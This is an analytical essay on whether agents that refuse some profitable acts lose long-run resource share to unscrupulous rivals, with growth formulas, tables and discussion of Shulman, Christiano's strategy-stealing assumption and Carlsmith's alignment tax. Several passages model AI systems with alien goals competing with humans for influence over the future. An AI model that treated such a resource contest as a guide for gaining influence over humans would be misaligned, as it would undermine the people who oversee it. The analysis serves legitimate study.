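# Compounding Growth Handicaps, Bounded Resources and the Long-Run Share of Morally Constrained Agents

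## The question and the two usual answers

A morally constrained agent is a person, group, state, civilization or AI system that refuses some profitable acts because it thinks them wrong. Economists, futurists and philosophers have asked how such an agent fares over very long periods against a rival willing to do anything profitable. If the refusals slow the agent's growth slightly every year, the gap between the two widens, and writers disagree about how large it eventually becomes. One answer is that the constrained agent ends up with almost nothing. The other is that growth stops while the gap is still small, so the constrained agent keeps most of what it would have had without its moral constraints.

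Suppose a constrained agent and a rival begin with equal resources and have no other competitors. The rival's growth rate is 2 percent a year. The constrained agent turns down certain deals, and its growth rate is 1.9 percent. An agent's share is the fraction of all resources that it controls. The odds are the constrained agent's resources divided by the rival's, and its share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The odds start at 1 and are multiplied each year by 1.019/1.020, or about 0.999. The constrained agent's share falls from 50 percent to 48 percent after a century, 27 percent after a thousand years, and less than a hundredth of one percent after ten thousand.

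The constrained agent never gets poorer in this example. Over the first thousand years its resources multiply about 150 million times, while the rival's multiply about 400 million times. It only falls behind the rival, which matters most if total resources are finite, because then neither agent can use what the other controls. Saturation is the point at which no unclaimed resources remain and total growth stops. Most of the disagreement is about how soon saturation comes and what happens after it.

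Here, a moral constraint restricts the means an agent will use to pursue its goals. Two agents with different goals can still gather resources in the same way, and then neither has a handicap. An agent that will not lie, steal or enslave has fewer ways to gather resources, whatever it plans to do with them later.

### The compounding answer

The economist Robin Hanson briefly states the first view in *Long Views Are Competitive*. He argues that the further ahead people plan, the more they have to reckon with competition. Somebody who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and betray friends, but somebody who cares about the next decade has to earn a living, keep those friends, and compete with other people for both. Small disadvantages also matter more over longer periods. A firm with mildly higher production costs than its competitors will almost certainly survive the year, but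 its chances over several decades are worse. Similarly, the longer a species remains at a disadvantage, the less likely it is to outlast its rival. Hanson thinks that most people who claim to take a long view ignore this because they assume that somebody will bring competition under control.

The argument needs only two premises, that the disadvantage persists and that the contest does too. If both hold, the size of the disadvantage affects only how long the constrained agent takes to dwindle. Hanson also expects rivals to make things worse. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* describes a world where alliances struggle to shape the future, each looking for any small edge and trying to undermine the others' strategies, and most of them lose.

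Neither essay contains a calculation, but the arithmetic is simple. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) define "growth regret" as the growth per generation that a population gives up by not behaving in the way its environment rewards most. They measure it in natural-log units. After 100 generations, a population with a regret of 0.01 is about 37 percent as large as one that started at the same size and behaved optimally. If these were the only two populations, its share of the total would have fallen from 50 percent to 27 percent.

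The same paper gives reason to doubt the premise that the disadvantage persists. Brennan and colleagues model copies of an AI agent that must choose, in each generation, between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made it reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations. A population that always pursues the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, on average after five generations. A population that always observes the rule dies out even sooner on average, the first time the environment rewards the task. Growth is fastest when 80 percent of the copies pursue the task and 20 percent observe the rule. The model is deliberately severe, because a wrong choice leaves no offspring at all. For the compounding answer, it shows only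 that whether a scruple slows growth depends on what the environment rewards.

Beren Millidge goes further in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk about a future with many competing AI systems. He argues that cooperation is itself a strong competitive strategy, because a group that holds together overpowers individuals who fight one another, and that kindness, honour and anger at cheats evolved largely to keep such groups together. On this account, some scruples help the agents who hold them at least as much as they hinder them. Millidge says this requires agents that have roughly equal power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. He also points out that fierce competition among plankton has not produced a single winning species. When one kind becomes common, others evolve to exploit it, and its advantage shrinks.

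These are good reasons to doubt that every moral constraint is a handicap. They are much weaker when the constraint protects beings that can offer nothing in return, or forbids an act that no one would ever detect or punish. Some refusals surely do slow an agent's growth, and the compounding answer still needs a reply in those cases.

### The bounded answer

The usual reply is that the arithmetic is correct, but growth cannot continue long enough for the handicap to have a large effect. In the example above, ten thousand years of growth at 2 percent would multiply the rival's resources by a number with 87 digits, which exceeds common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must stop or become very slow long before then. If growth stops when the constrained agent's share is 48 percent, and holdings are secure from then on, the share stays at 48 percent.

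Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the far future, gave this reply its best-known form in 2012. He imagined two advanced civilizations, close neighbours in an otherwise empty universe, that begin to settle space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can, and they produce little welfare, or even create misery. Shulman concluded that the Locusts have almost no advantage, because the Eudaimonians can also travel at close to top speed until they arrive at the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start producing welfare. Carrying the instructions for that later stage would slow their probes very slightly.

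Shulman's conclusion depends on reachable resources being finite. Because space is expanding, distant galaxies recede, and a ship leaving now could only ever get to some of them, which make up the reachable universe. Shulman granted that if unclaimed resources went on forever in every direction, any speed penalty would eventually be ruinous.

Shulman's result also depends on the Eudaimonians being able to postpone pursuing what they value. They want a different end from the Locusts but lose little by waiting for it, so while the race lasts they are willing to do whatever the Locusts do, including burning resources for speed where that gains more than it wastes. A morally constrained civilization, such as one that refuses to dismantle inhabited planets for fuel, cannot postpone its refusal until the race is over, because the refusal applies during the race. Shulman's contest shows that good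 ends need not be a handicap in a finite universe, but how much a restriction on means would handicap a civilization in the same race has to be calculated separately.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up by copying their rivals. Seven years later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano turned copying into a general principle in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He considers a world in which AI systems with goals alien to ours control 1 percent of all resources and humans control the other 99 percent. One might hope that humans would then get about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. This hope rests on the assumption that for any strategy the AI systems could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use a counterpart and gain about as much. The "stealing" in the title means imitation.

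Influence here means what Christiano calls flexible influence, whose holder can decide later what to use it for. Examples include energy, money and unsettled territory, but not a finished monument. The restriction matters because agents with different goals all want flexible resources, so their success in getting them can be compared. In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI and decision theory, observed that people conflate this claim, which is only about shares of influence, with the stronger claim that a similar amount of influence would also lead to an acceptable outcome.

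The 99 percent figure rests on a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Several players each choose an action and then divide a prize of size 1, with no negative shares. The game is symmetric, so if players swap actions, they also swap payoffs. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect the division. Taylor proved that a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact is, provided that the coalition knows how the other players choose.

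To prove this, let k = 100, so that the large coalition has 99 percent of the players and the small one has 1 percent. The large coalition splits into 99 groups, each the size of the small coalition. Each group then chooses its actions independently, by the same rule (possibly a random one) that the small coalition uses. By symmetry, all 100 have the same expected payoff, so the small coalition expects 1 percent. When k = 2, as with the two equal agents at the start of this section, the constrained agent can secure half by doing as its rival does.

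Between the round fractions, this guarantee can fall short of proportional. For example, suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour share the prize equally. Two of the players are allies and pick one colour each. If the other three all pick the same colour, the ally who picked the other colour takes the whole prize. If the three split two and one, one ally and one of the three share the prize. So the three never get more than half the prize, even though they are 60 percent of the players.

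A coalition with less than half of the players has no general guarantee. Taylor describes a game that pays only those who match the most popular action. A majority can agree privately on one action out of a great many, and outsiders will hardly ever guess it. So if a constrained agent has already fallen behind, the theorem does not guarantee that it can hold its position.

An agent can copy a rival without understanding everything the rival understands. Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, gives an example in which the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and people are buying solar panels that absorb one colour or the other. If 60 percent of the panels sold absorb green, an agent can spend 60 percent of its own panel budget on green and 40 percent on blue. It will then generate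 the same fraction of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns. Taylor expected space settlement to work similarly. Unless a catastrophe prevents it altogether, humans should end up with a percentage of cosmic resources close to their percentage of power when settlement begins. Taylor acknowledged that real copying is harder, because a plan that gains resources in one place may gain none in another. The copier has to reproduce the rival's method of choosing a plan to fit the circumstances, and Taylor left open how it could do that.

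Refusing to use certain means breaks the symmetry at an earlier point. In the proof, each group copies its rival's rule for choosing actions. If that rule sometimes selects theft, an agent that refuses to steal cannot follow it, and the step that made all the groups equal fails. Differences in the players' sets of actions therefore matter a good deal to the copying proof, although Taylor remarked when setting up the game that they would make no difference. The constrained agent can still copy everything else and replace the forbidden act with the best permitted one, so its loss depends on how good the substitute is.

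If the substitute leaves the agent with 99.9 percent of what the forbidden act would have brought it, the loss hardly matters in a single round. But if the agents play again every year with whatever they hold, the odds fall by a tenth of a percent each time, almost exactly as in the example that opened this section. The strategy-stealing assumption can therefore be nearly true every year and still fail badly over ten thousand years, though it would hold up well if growth ended after a hundred.

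### What an estimate needs

Four things determine which answer is closer to the truth for a given agent. The first is the kind of handicap the constraint imposes. A one-time loss at the start lowers the odds once, while a lower growth rate lowers them again every year. The second is how much growth is left, measured by the factor by which the rival's resources will multiply before saturation. The third is the rules of the race for unclaimed resources, since a slightly slower party may lose only a thin outer layer of territory or may end up surrounded. The fourth is how secure holdings are after saturation. A 48 percent share at saturation is worth a great deal if its owner can defend it easily, and perhaps very little if the rival can keep taking pieces of it.

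## Identifying what kind of cost the constraint imposes

Moral constraints impose five common kinds of cost, and a single principle can impose several at once. The costs differ mainly in whether they compound and what they compound with.

### Five kinds of cost

A one-off loss reduces an agent's resources but not its later growth rate. Suppose a state and its rival have equal resources, and the state gives back seized land that makes up a tenth of its own. If the land goes to a third party, the ratio of the state's resources to its rival's falls from 1 to 0.9, and its share of what the two hold falls from 50 percent to 47. If the rival gets the land, the share falls to 45 percent. Either way the loss does not compound, because both sides grow at the same rate afterwards.

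A fixed handicap (δ) lowers growth by the same number of percentage points every year, whatever the rival's growth rate, so its cost compounds with time. For example, a community that refuses to abandon members too old or ill to work might spend 0.1 percent of its wealth each year on their care. A proportional handicap (ε) reduces the growth rate by a constant fraction, as when an investor who refuses to back firms that use forced labour might give up a twentieth of the return on every investment. This cost compounds with growth, so the damage comes sooner in a fast-growing economy.

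When the rival grows at 2 percent, the community and the investor both grow at 1.9 percent, so nobody could tell them apart. When the rival grows at 20 percent, the community grows at 19.9 percent and the investor at 19. Each time the rival doubles its resources, the community's odds fall by 3.4 percent in the slower economy but only 0.3 percent in the faster one, while the investor's odds fall by more than 3 percent in both. If growth is very rapid, fixed handicaps like the community's therefore matter much less than proportional ones like the investor's.

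In a race to settle space, a civilization that stops to check each star system for life before settling it might average 99 percent of its rival's speed. It would fall further behind every year, but the ratio of the distances would stay at 0.99. If the two spread outwards as spheres through separate regions of non-expanding space, the slower one would always have 97 percent of the faster one's volume, so the loss would not compound. The loss can be far larger if the rival reaches the same systems first and blocks the way.

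The last kind of cost is a greater chance of losing what one holds. A state that refuses to threaten its enemy's cities, for example, may be worse at deterring attack. This cost compounds over time and, unlike the others, can continue after growth has ended. If the two sides are equal at saturation and the rival then seizes 0.1 percent of the state's remaining holdings each year, the state's share falls to 18 percent after a thousand years. A fixed growth handicap of 0.1 percentage points a year would have left it with 27 percent over the same period, because the rival does not gain what a slower grower fails to earn.

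Assadi describes a very large historical loss of this sort in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming produced more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than foragers. Foragers presumably had no moral objection to farming, but a people that did object would have been in the same position.

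Practices that put a group at a disadvantage can still last a long time. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. He warns against reading too much into such cases, because they arise under conditions that may not last. Many people now live far above subsistence, and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to weed out practices that are a disadvantage at any one stage.

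### Putting values off until later

Some values barely slow an agent's growth during a competition, because the agent can wait to act on them. Shulman's Eudaimonians, for example, waited until they had settled their last galaxy. Christiano (2013) made the general argument slightly later, in *Why might the future be good?*, in reply to the common view that competition favours selfishness. He argued that anyone who cares about the far future has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whatever they eventually want. If someone who wants a universe full of happy people started making people happy at once, a neighbour who wants a universe full of copies of himself could expand unopposed. They would do better to secure a decent share first and use it to make people happy later. Competition would then select for patience, but not for one patient agent's goals over another's.

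Christiano gives two reasons why history does not look much like this. Animals do not plan toward distant goals, so the ones that multiply are those whose immediate drives happen to make them multiply. People and organizations plan further ahead, but they pass on their values badly. Children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation must hire from the general population, whose values gradually become the foundation's. Christiano expected both obstacles to shrink if people could build machines that plan well and create successors with chosen values.

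This deferral argument applies to constraints on what an agent uses resources for, but not to constraints on how she gains them. The investor who refuses to profit from forced labour cannot copy a rival's portfolio if some of the companies in it use such labour. Waiting doesn't help, because the labourers will have done the work before she spends the money. She could buy the shares anyway and plan to compensate the labourers out of her larger fortune, but the constraint forbids exactly that trade. She would be giving it up, and the calculation would treat her as an unconstrained rival who plans to spend heavily on compensation.

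Some ends cannot wait either. People who are hungry now will not be alive to benefit from a distribution in a thousand years. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considers AI systems that serve humans and have to keep them alive throughout a conflict, while a rival that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague. He thinks humans could be put into storage and revived afterwards, though most people would hate the idea. Protecting them in the meantime imposes a cost of the fifth kind, a greater chance of losing what one holds. A value can wait if the agent would consider it honoured even when acted on only after the competition is over.

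Even among patient agents, willingness to use any means could decide the outcome. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a 2024 critique of Christiano's essay, argues that fanatics also care about the far future and are more likely to seize power ruthlessly and silence dissent. In its model, patient people with values like Christiano's start as 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start as 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The fanatics overtake the first group early on, but the first group keeps growing at the expense of the impatient majority until it reaches just over 20 percent. By then fanatics make up about half the population, and the first group begins to decline. The critique concedes that fanatics are unlikely to keep a higher rate permanently. Still, the model illustrates why the evidence is hard to interpret, since a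 handicapped group can gain ground for a long time while losing to a faster one.

### Christiano's eleventh failure

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The last is that people care about things other than influence over the long-run future. In his example, AI systems hold 1 percent of the world's resources and spend all of it on future influence, while humans hold the other 99 percent and spend a tenth of it that way. Humans therefore spend 9.9 percent of the world's resources on future influence, so the AI systems get about 9 percent of that influence, which Christiano rounds to 10.

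He calls this a one-time advantage. As an approximation, he ignores what humans want in the near term and treats their long-term preferences as a smaller player with a tenth of the resources. A smaller player can still copy the AI systems' investments and grow as fast as they do. The human majority might even recover some of the loss by taxing savers. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai was not sure the advantage would occur only once, and added that even a single loss on this scale could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

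Whether the cost comes only once depends on how the humans spend. If they set aside a tenth of their resources at the start and never spend from it, the ratio of that reserve to the AI systems' resources stays at 9.9 to 1 as long as both sides earn the same return. If instead both sides earn 5 percent a year, the AI systems reinvest all of it, and the humans reinvest a tenth and consume the rest, the humans grow at 0.5 percent a year and the AI systems overtake them after about 105 years. Christiano's description fits only if the resources reserved for humans' long-term preferences cannot be spent on their short-term ones.

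A separate budget does not help with scruples about how to earn the money, because the part of the agent that invests for the future is the part that the scruples bind. Christiano concedes that people may have preferences about how they acquire resources, and that an agent "without such scruples could potentially pull ahead". If the preferences are strong, he thinks they probably violate the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He doubts that the effect would be large, since he expects most short-term preferences to be compatible with defence and gathering resources, but he is not confident.

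Suppose the humans set aside a tenth of their resources for the future, so that they begin with 9.9 to the AI systems' 1, and a refusal that recurs every year reduces their annual return to 4.9 percent while the AI systems earn 5. The AI systems' share of the resources set aside for the future rises from 9 percent to 21 percent after a thousand years, and to more than 99.9 percent after ten thousand. The refusal takes about 2,400 years to reduce the humans' resources relative to the AI systems' by as much as the humans did at the start by spending nine tenths of what they had on other things. Such a refusal is therefore not a one-time loss, though over a few centuries the loss from the initial spending is much larger.

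Some refusals recur forever without putting the agent further and further behind. Suppose an official has a million dollars invested at 5 percent and turns down a 1,000-dollar bribe every year, while a colleague with the same fortune takes the bribes and invests them at the same rate. The bribes have a present value of 20,000 dollars, which is 2 percent of the starting fortune, so the colleague's percentage lead approaches 2 percent and never exceeds it. The refusal is equivalent to a one-off loss because the bribe stays the same size while the fortunes grow. If the bribe were always 0.1 percent of the official's fortune, the colleague's percentage lead would grow without limit.

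The cost may also shrink as the agent finds better substitutes for what it refuses to do. If a handicap starts at 0.1 percentage points a year and halves every century as permitted methods catch up with forbidden ones, a constrained agent that begins equal to an unconstrained one never falls below odds of about 0.87, or a 46 percent share. So for a repeated refusal, the main questions are whether the forgone gain grows with the agent's resources and whether the agent gets better at doing without it.

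Laws against theft and slavery are familiar, rough examples of Christiano's exception for a majority that can crush the unscrupulous. They remove the handicap by making the forbidden act unprofitable for everybody, provided that the scrupulous are strong enough to enforce them and have no moral objection to doing so.

### Costs that come from the values themselves

In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of "alignment tax", the competitive disadvantage of making an AI system pursue what its makers want. The first is the extra effort it may take to direct a system towards good goals, for instance because goodness is harder to measure than clicks on a web page. The second can come from the content of the values. Even if engineers eliminated the first kind, an AI system with exactly the right values might still lose ground because those values forbid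 it to lie or steal. The first is a technical problem that research might solve, but research cannot remove the second without changing the values.

Carlsmith lists several ways in which good values may put an agent at a disadvantage, and these disadvantages are of different kinds. His most worrying case is an agent that values expansion for its own sake, like Shulman's Locusts, and would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to keep the galaxy would have to expand more slowly. Rules against lying, cheating and stealing usually reduce growth, and so does avoiding a strategy because it depends on suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Good agents may have frail humans to protect and may find it harder to persuade people of their values, and both make it easier for them to lose what they have. Stopping to reflect may delay an agent only once, at the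 start, or it may delay every step, so that the agent keeps falling behind. Carlsmith also points out that some agents care less about whether their successors share their values, and so save the resources needed to make sure.

He separates all of these from arms races and similar contests that leave every side worse off. Everyone in such a contest would benefit from an agreement to stop, so better means of coordination might produce one. An agent that wants expansion for its own sake has no reason to accept such an agreement. A rival that steals for gain is an intermediate case, since it might accept a general ban on theft if it loses more to other thieves than it gains by stealing.

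An audience member pointed out that bad agents may have inhibitions too. Carlsmith agreed that there would be no asymmetry if a rival had the same moral rules, and said his argument was a little unfair because it let him choose whichever rival would do best. He thought it would be surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over good ones, but the rivals that actually arise may not include one with that advantage.

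The handicap in the calculation is therefore the difference in growth between two agents. If honesty lowers one agent's growth by 0.3 percentage points a year and a religious ban on lending at interest lowers the other's by 0.2, the handicap is 0.1 points. This is encouraging when there is only one rival, but less so when there are many, because an agent's share eventually depends on the fastest-growing of them. Suppose agents that share a moral constraint hold 99 percent of all resources and grow at 1.9 percent a year, while an agent without the constraint holds 1 percent and grows at 2 percent. The agent without the constraint will control half of all resources after about 4,700 years. Widely shared constraints greatly delay this shift, but that agent's share keeps rising unless the others restrain it or growth ends first.

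### The cost of keeping one's values

Deferral also assumes that the agent will still have the same values when it finally acts. Some critics think that keeping those values stable puts the agent at a disadvantage. An agent that wants something specific in the far future has to check that every successor, copy and redesigned version of itself wants the same thing. An agent that is content for any successor to hold power can skip the checks, copy itself freely and experiment with new designs. Some colonies that broke away from their parent countries became extremely influential. A parent country that had refused to found any colony it could not control would have had less effect on the world.

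An agent that takes no care over its successors soon has none that resemble it, so the critics expect competition to favour an intermediate amount of care. That would still disadvantage an agent whose whole plan depends on keeping its values exactly as they are.

Defenders of deferral reply that a civilization able to take stars apart could verify a successor with a tiny fraction of its energy, and would lose far more to a hostile one. Developing the checks might take a lot of resources the first time, but later upgrades could use the same theory. Critics answer that the task changes as minds become more capable, so a method that works for one generation may fail for the next. The defenders' account implies a one-off loss, while the critics' implies a loss that recurs with every major redesign and compounds. Nobody knows which account is right about minds that do not yet exist.

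A morally constrained agent has more at stake in this dispute than the Eudaimonians, because it has to pass on its refusals as well as its goals. If the refusals slow growth, any successor that drops them will outgrow those that keep them.

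## Calculating the loss while resources are still growing

The loss from slower growth is easiest to calculate if growth never stops, and adding an end point afterwards takes only one more step.

### The share equation

Let C be the constrained agent's resources and R the rival's. R grows at a rate g and C at g − δ, where δ is a fixed handicap. After t years, R has been multiplied by exp(gt) and C by exp((g − δ)t), so the odds, C/R, have been multiplied by exp(−δt), which doesn't depend on g. This is exact if growth compounds continuously and approximately true if it compounds yearly.

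If the constrained agent's share is s, the odds are s/(1 − s). The logarithm of the odds falls by δ every year, and a small change in s changes that logarithm by 1/(s(1 − s)) times as much. It follows that

ds/dt = −δs(1 − s).

The share falls fastest when it is one half, because the product s(1 − s) is largest there. With δ at 1 percent a year, an agent with half of all resources loses a quarter of a percentage point in a year, while an agent with 99 percent loses only a hundredth of a point.

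Starting from equal shares, the constrained agents' share falls to 1 percent when the odds reach 1/99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes 4.6/δ years, which is 460 years if δ is 1 percent a year and 4,600 years if it is 0.1 percent. Each further tenfold fall takes another 2.3/δ years, and the share never reaches zero.

The curve is symmetrical, so a share takes as long to fall from 99 percent to 50 percent as from 50 percent to 1 percent. An agent that starts with 99 percent and a handicap of one point still has 93 percent after 200 years. It could easily conclude that its scruples barely affect its share, although that share is on course to fall close to zero.

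### Adding an end to growth

Suppose growth stops once the rival's resources have multiplied by a growth factor G. If this takes T years, a fixed handicap multiplies the odds by exp(−δT), and the share then stops falling.

A proportional handicap gives a different formula. The constrained agent's growth rate is now (1 − ε)g, so when the rival's resources have multiplied by G, the constrained agent's have multiplied by G^(1 − ε). Dividing one by the other, the odds have multiplied by

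G^(−ε).

The formula does not include time, so the growth rate g can rise, fall or stop for a century without changing the result, as long as the constrained agent's rate stays the same fraction below the rival's. Each time the rival's resources double, the odds are multiplied by 2^(−ε). Growing from 1 to G takes the same number of doublings at any speed, so faster growth brings the same total loss sooner.

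Power use is a convenient example because its upper limit within the solar system is known. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 2×10¹³ watts. The Sun puts out about 4×10²⁶ watts. Growing from current use to the Sun's full output means a G of roughly 10¹³, or 43 doublings. If two agents begin as equals and ε is 1 percent, the odds fall to 0.74 and the constrained agent ends up with 43 percent of the total. If ε is 10 percent, the odds fall to 0.05 and its share to 5 percent.

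The ratio is closer to 2×10¹³, but the extra doubling only lowers the figure from 43 percent to 42. G also measures the rival's growth, while the Sun's output limits the total. A rival that starts with half and ends up with nearly everything grows by almost twice the factor that the total does, which again adds at most one doubling.

The value of G depends on the end point. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that solar power collected on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, and that collecting it in space could add another factor of a billion. The physicist Tom Murphy calculates in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* that growth of about 2 percent a year would raise energy use to the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way within 2,500 years, which is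 a G of about 10²⁴. The table gives the constrained agent's final share for these cases, and for an economy that produces as much per atom in the galaxy as the whole world does today, when both agents start with 50 percent.

| Growth factor G | What it corresponds to | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Solar power collected on Earth | 49.8% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| 10¹³ | The Sun's whole output | 49.3% | 42.6% | 4.8% |
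| 10²⁴ | All the starlight in the Milky Way | 48.6% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| 10⁷⁰ | One present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy | 46.0% | 16.6% | 0.00001% |

### When the loss is modest

The loss depends only on the product x = ε ln G, because G^(−ε) equals exp(−ε ln G). An agent that starts with half the resources ends with a share of 1/(1 + exp(x)), which is close to 1/2 − x/4 when x is small. The agent ends with 47.5 percent at x = 0.1, 27 percent at x = 1, and less than 5 percent at x = 3, so the loss is modest only when x is well below 1. For growth up to the Sun's output, ln G is about 30, so ε has to be well below one thirtieth, or about 3 percent.

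An error in ε therefore distorts an estimate far more than an error in G. A thousandfold error in G changes ln G by only 7, while a tenfold error in ε can change the estimated loss from 43 percent to 5 percent.

The final share also depends on the starting share. With a 10 percent handicap and a G of 10¹³, an agent that starts with 99 percent ends with 83 percent, while one that starts with 1 percent ends with 0.05 percent, a twentieth of what it had. The odds shrink by the same factor in both cases, but this removes a much smaller fraction of a large share than of a small one.

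### Costs that do depend on speed

Fast growth makes a fixed handicap less damaging, as with the community that cares for its old and ill members, but makes a one-off delay more damaging. A state that spends two years deliberating before it joins an industrial boom falls behind by however much its rival grows in that time. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes this point about military power, noting that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

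The next table compares the final shares of three constrained agents when G is 10¹³. Each agent starts equal to its rival and draws on the same pool.

| Rival's growth | Time to saturation | ε = 1% | δ = 0.1 points a year | Two-year delay at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1,500 years | 43% | 18% | 49% |
| Doubling every year | 43 years | 43% | 49% | 20% |
| Doubling every month | 3.6 years | 43% | 49.9% | 0.000006% |

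So a moral principle that requires a pause for reflection causes almost no loss in a slow economy and a ruinous loss in a very fast one. A principle that requires a fixed yearly sacrifice has the opposite pattern. We therefore need some idea of how fast growth might be to judge which constraints an agent can sustain, even though a proportional handicap causes the same loss at any speed.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

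World output has doubled roughly every few decades in recent history. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says that the human population doubled every quarter of a million years before farming and every thousand years after it, and that the economy has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Extrapolating from these changes of pace, he suggests that another could come within a century, after which the economy might double every two weeks. This estimate is weakly supported because it rests on only a few past transitions.

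More recent estimates start from how factories work. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, used US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. He assumed that robots and computers replace all human labour and that production methods otherwise stay the same. He then calculated the fastest rate at which the industries together could reproduce themselves. After allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, he found that an economy that reinvested all its output would double in nine to fourteen months.

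Today's economy cannot do this because nobody can manufacture the workers to staff an extra factory. Binder points out that people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Full automation removes the shortage of workers.

*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026) examines how fast energy supply could grow with better designs. A solar panel that has to last only one year can be a thin plastic film, which takes very little energy to make. The paper calculates that a power system built from such panels could double in ten days to a month. It is less clear whether robots and computer chips could keep up, because their supply chains are much longer.

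These are upper limits on growth, and actual growth might be far slower. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. An introduction to Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says the analysis shows that such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Difficulty finding new ideas could also slow growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites an estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Binder's calculation avoids this objection because it assumes no new ideas, but growth over 43 doublings would surely need some.

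The constrained agent keeps a larger share if growth stops early. If the world economy grew only 20-fold and then stopped, an agent that began with an equal share and had a 10 percent handicap would end with 43 percent. It would end with the same share if it had a 1 percent handicap and growth continued up to the Sun's output.

The input-output calculation also gives some idea of how large ε might be. In such an economy, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the fraction of output that its owners reinvest. Binder compares two countries of equal size, one of which reinvests everything and the other half. After two years the thriftier country produces about twice as much. The other country has a proportional handicap of 50 percent. If both kept reinvesting at these rates until G reached 10¹³, the slower country would have about three ten-millionths of the total.

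A country that always gives a tenth of its output to people in need has a handicap of about 10 percent if its rival reinvests the equivalent tenth. But people's needs may not grow as fast as the economy. Binder estimates that raising everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take somewhat more than ten times today's physical output. Suppose that a country produces a hundred times today's world output and from then on spends a constant ten times today's world output on meeting these needs. Because this expense does not grow with the economy, it reduces the country's final resources by a tenth, and the country's share ends at 47 percent. If the country had instead kept giving away a tenth of its growing output until it reached the same end point, its share would have fallen to 7 percent.

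Some refusals cause much larger losses than either. Binder imagines the United States giving up automated production while China does not. If the US economy kept growing at 2 percent a year while China's doubled every year, then after 43 years the United States would be 2.4 times richer and China ten trillion times richer. Binder uses the example to argue that bans would be hard to sustain, since some country would always be tempted to go ahead.

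### Growth that depends on size

The formula G^(−ε) assumes that the constrained agent's growth rate stays a constant fraction below the rival's. This assumption fails if size itself speeds up growth, because an agent that falls behind in size then also falls further behind in growth rate.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how this might happen. If AI can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more workers, who produce more output and improve technology. Its growth rate may then rise as it grows. If each country relies only on its own economy, a small lead grows until the leader produces more than 99 percent of world output.

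In the simplest model of this kind, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two countries start at the same size and follow this model, but a moral constraint makes one grow 1 percent more slowly than the other would at the same size. By the time the rival has grown 1,000-fold, the constrained country has grown only 91-fold and has 8 percent of the total. Under the ordinary formula, it would have had 48 percent. The constrained country never gets much beyond 100 times its original size, while the rival keeps growing until it reaches physical limits.

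Real countries trade, and Forethought points out that the size that matters is then that of the whole trading bloc. Countries that are behind can also copy technology that others invented, as Japan and later China did in the twentieth century. If the constrained country and its rival trade freely and share technology, their growth rates rise together as the joint economy grows. The constrained country's rate can then stay a constant fraction below its rival's, and G^(−ε) applies again.

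The rival may prefer not to trade. Any group with more than half of world output could, in principle, trade only among its own members and outgrow everyone else. If two agents start as equals, even a slight handicap puts the constrained one below half. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its own companies would resist this because they would want to sell abroad. This makes the 8 percent outcome unlikely by default, but a handicapped agent would be unwise to rely on a rival's goodwill for access to technology.

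### One pool or two territories

The shares in both tables assume that the agents draw on a single pool and that each claims resources only as it becomes able to use them. The slower agent then permanently loses whatever the faster one reaches first.

Suppose instead that a treaty gives each side half of the Sun's output before either can use it, and both sides comply. If the rival doubles every year, it fills its half after 43 years. A constrained agent with a 10 percent handicap is then using only a twentieth as much power. But the agent's half is still available, and the agent fills it about five years later. From then on, both sides use the same amount of power. The Sun should last about another five billion years, so the five-year delay is roughly a billionth of the time available.

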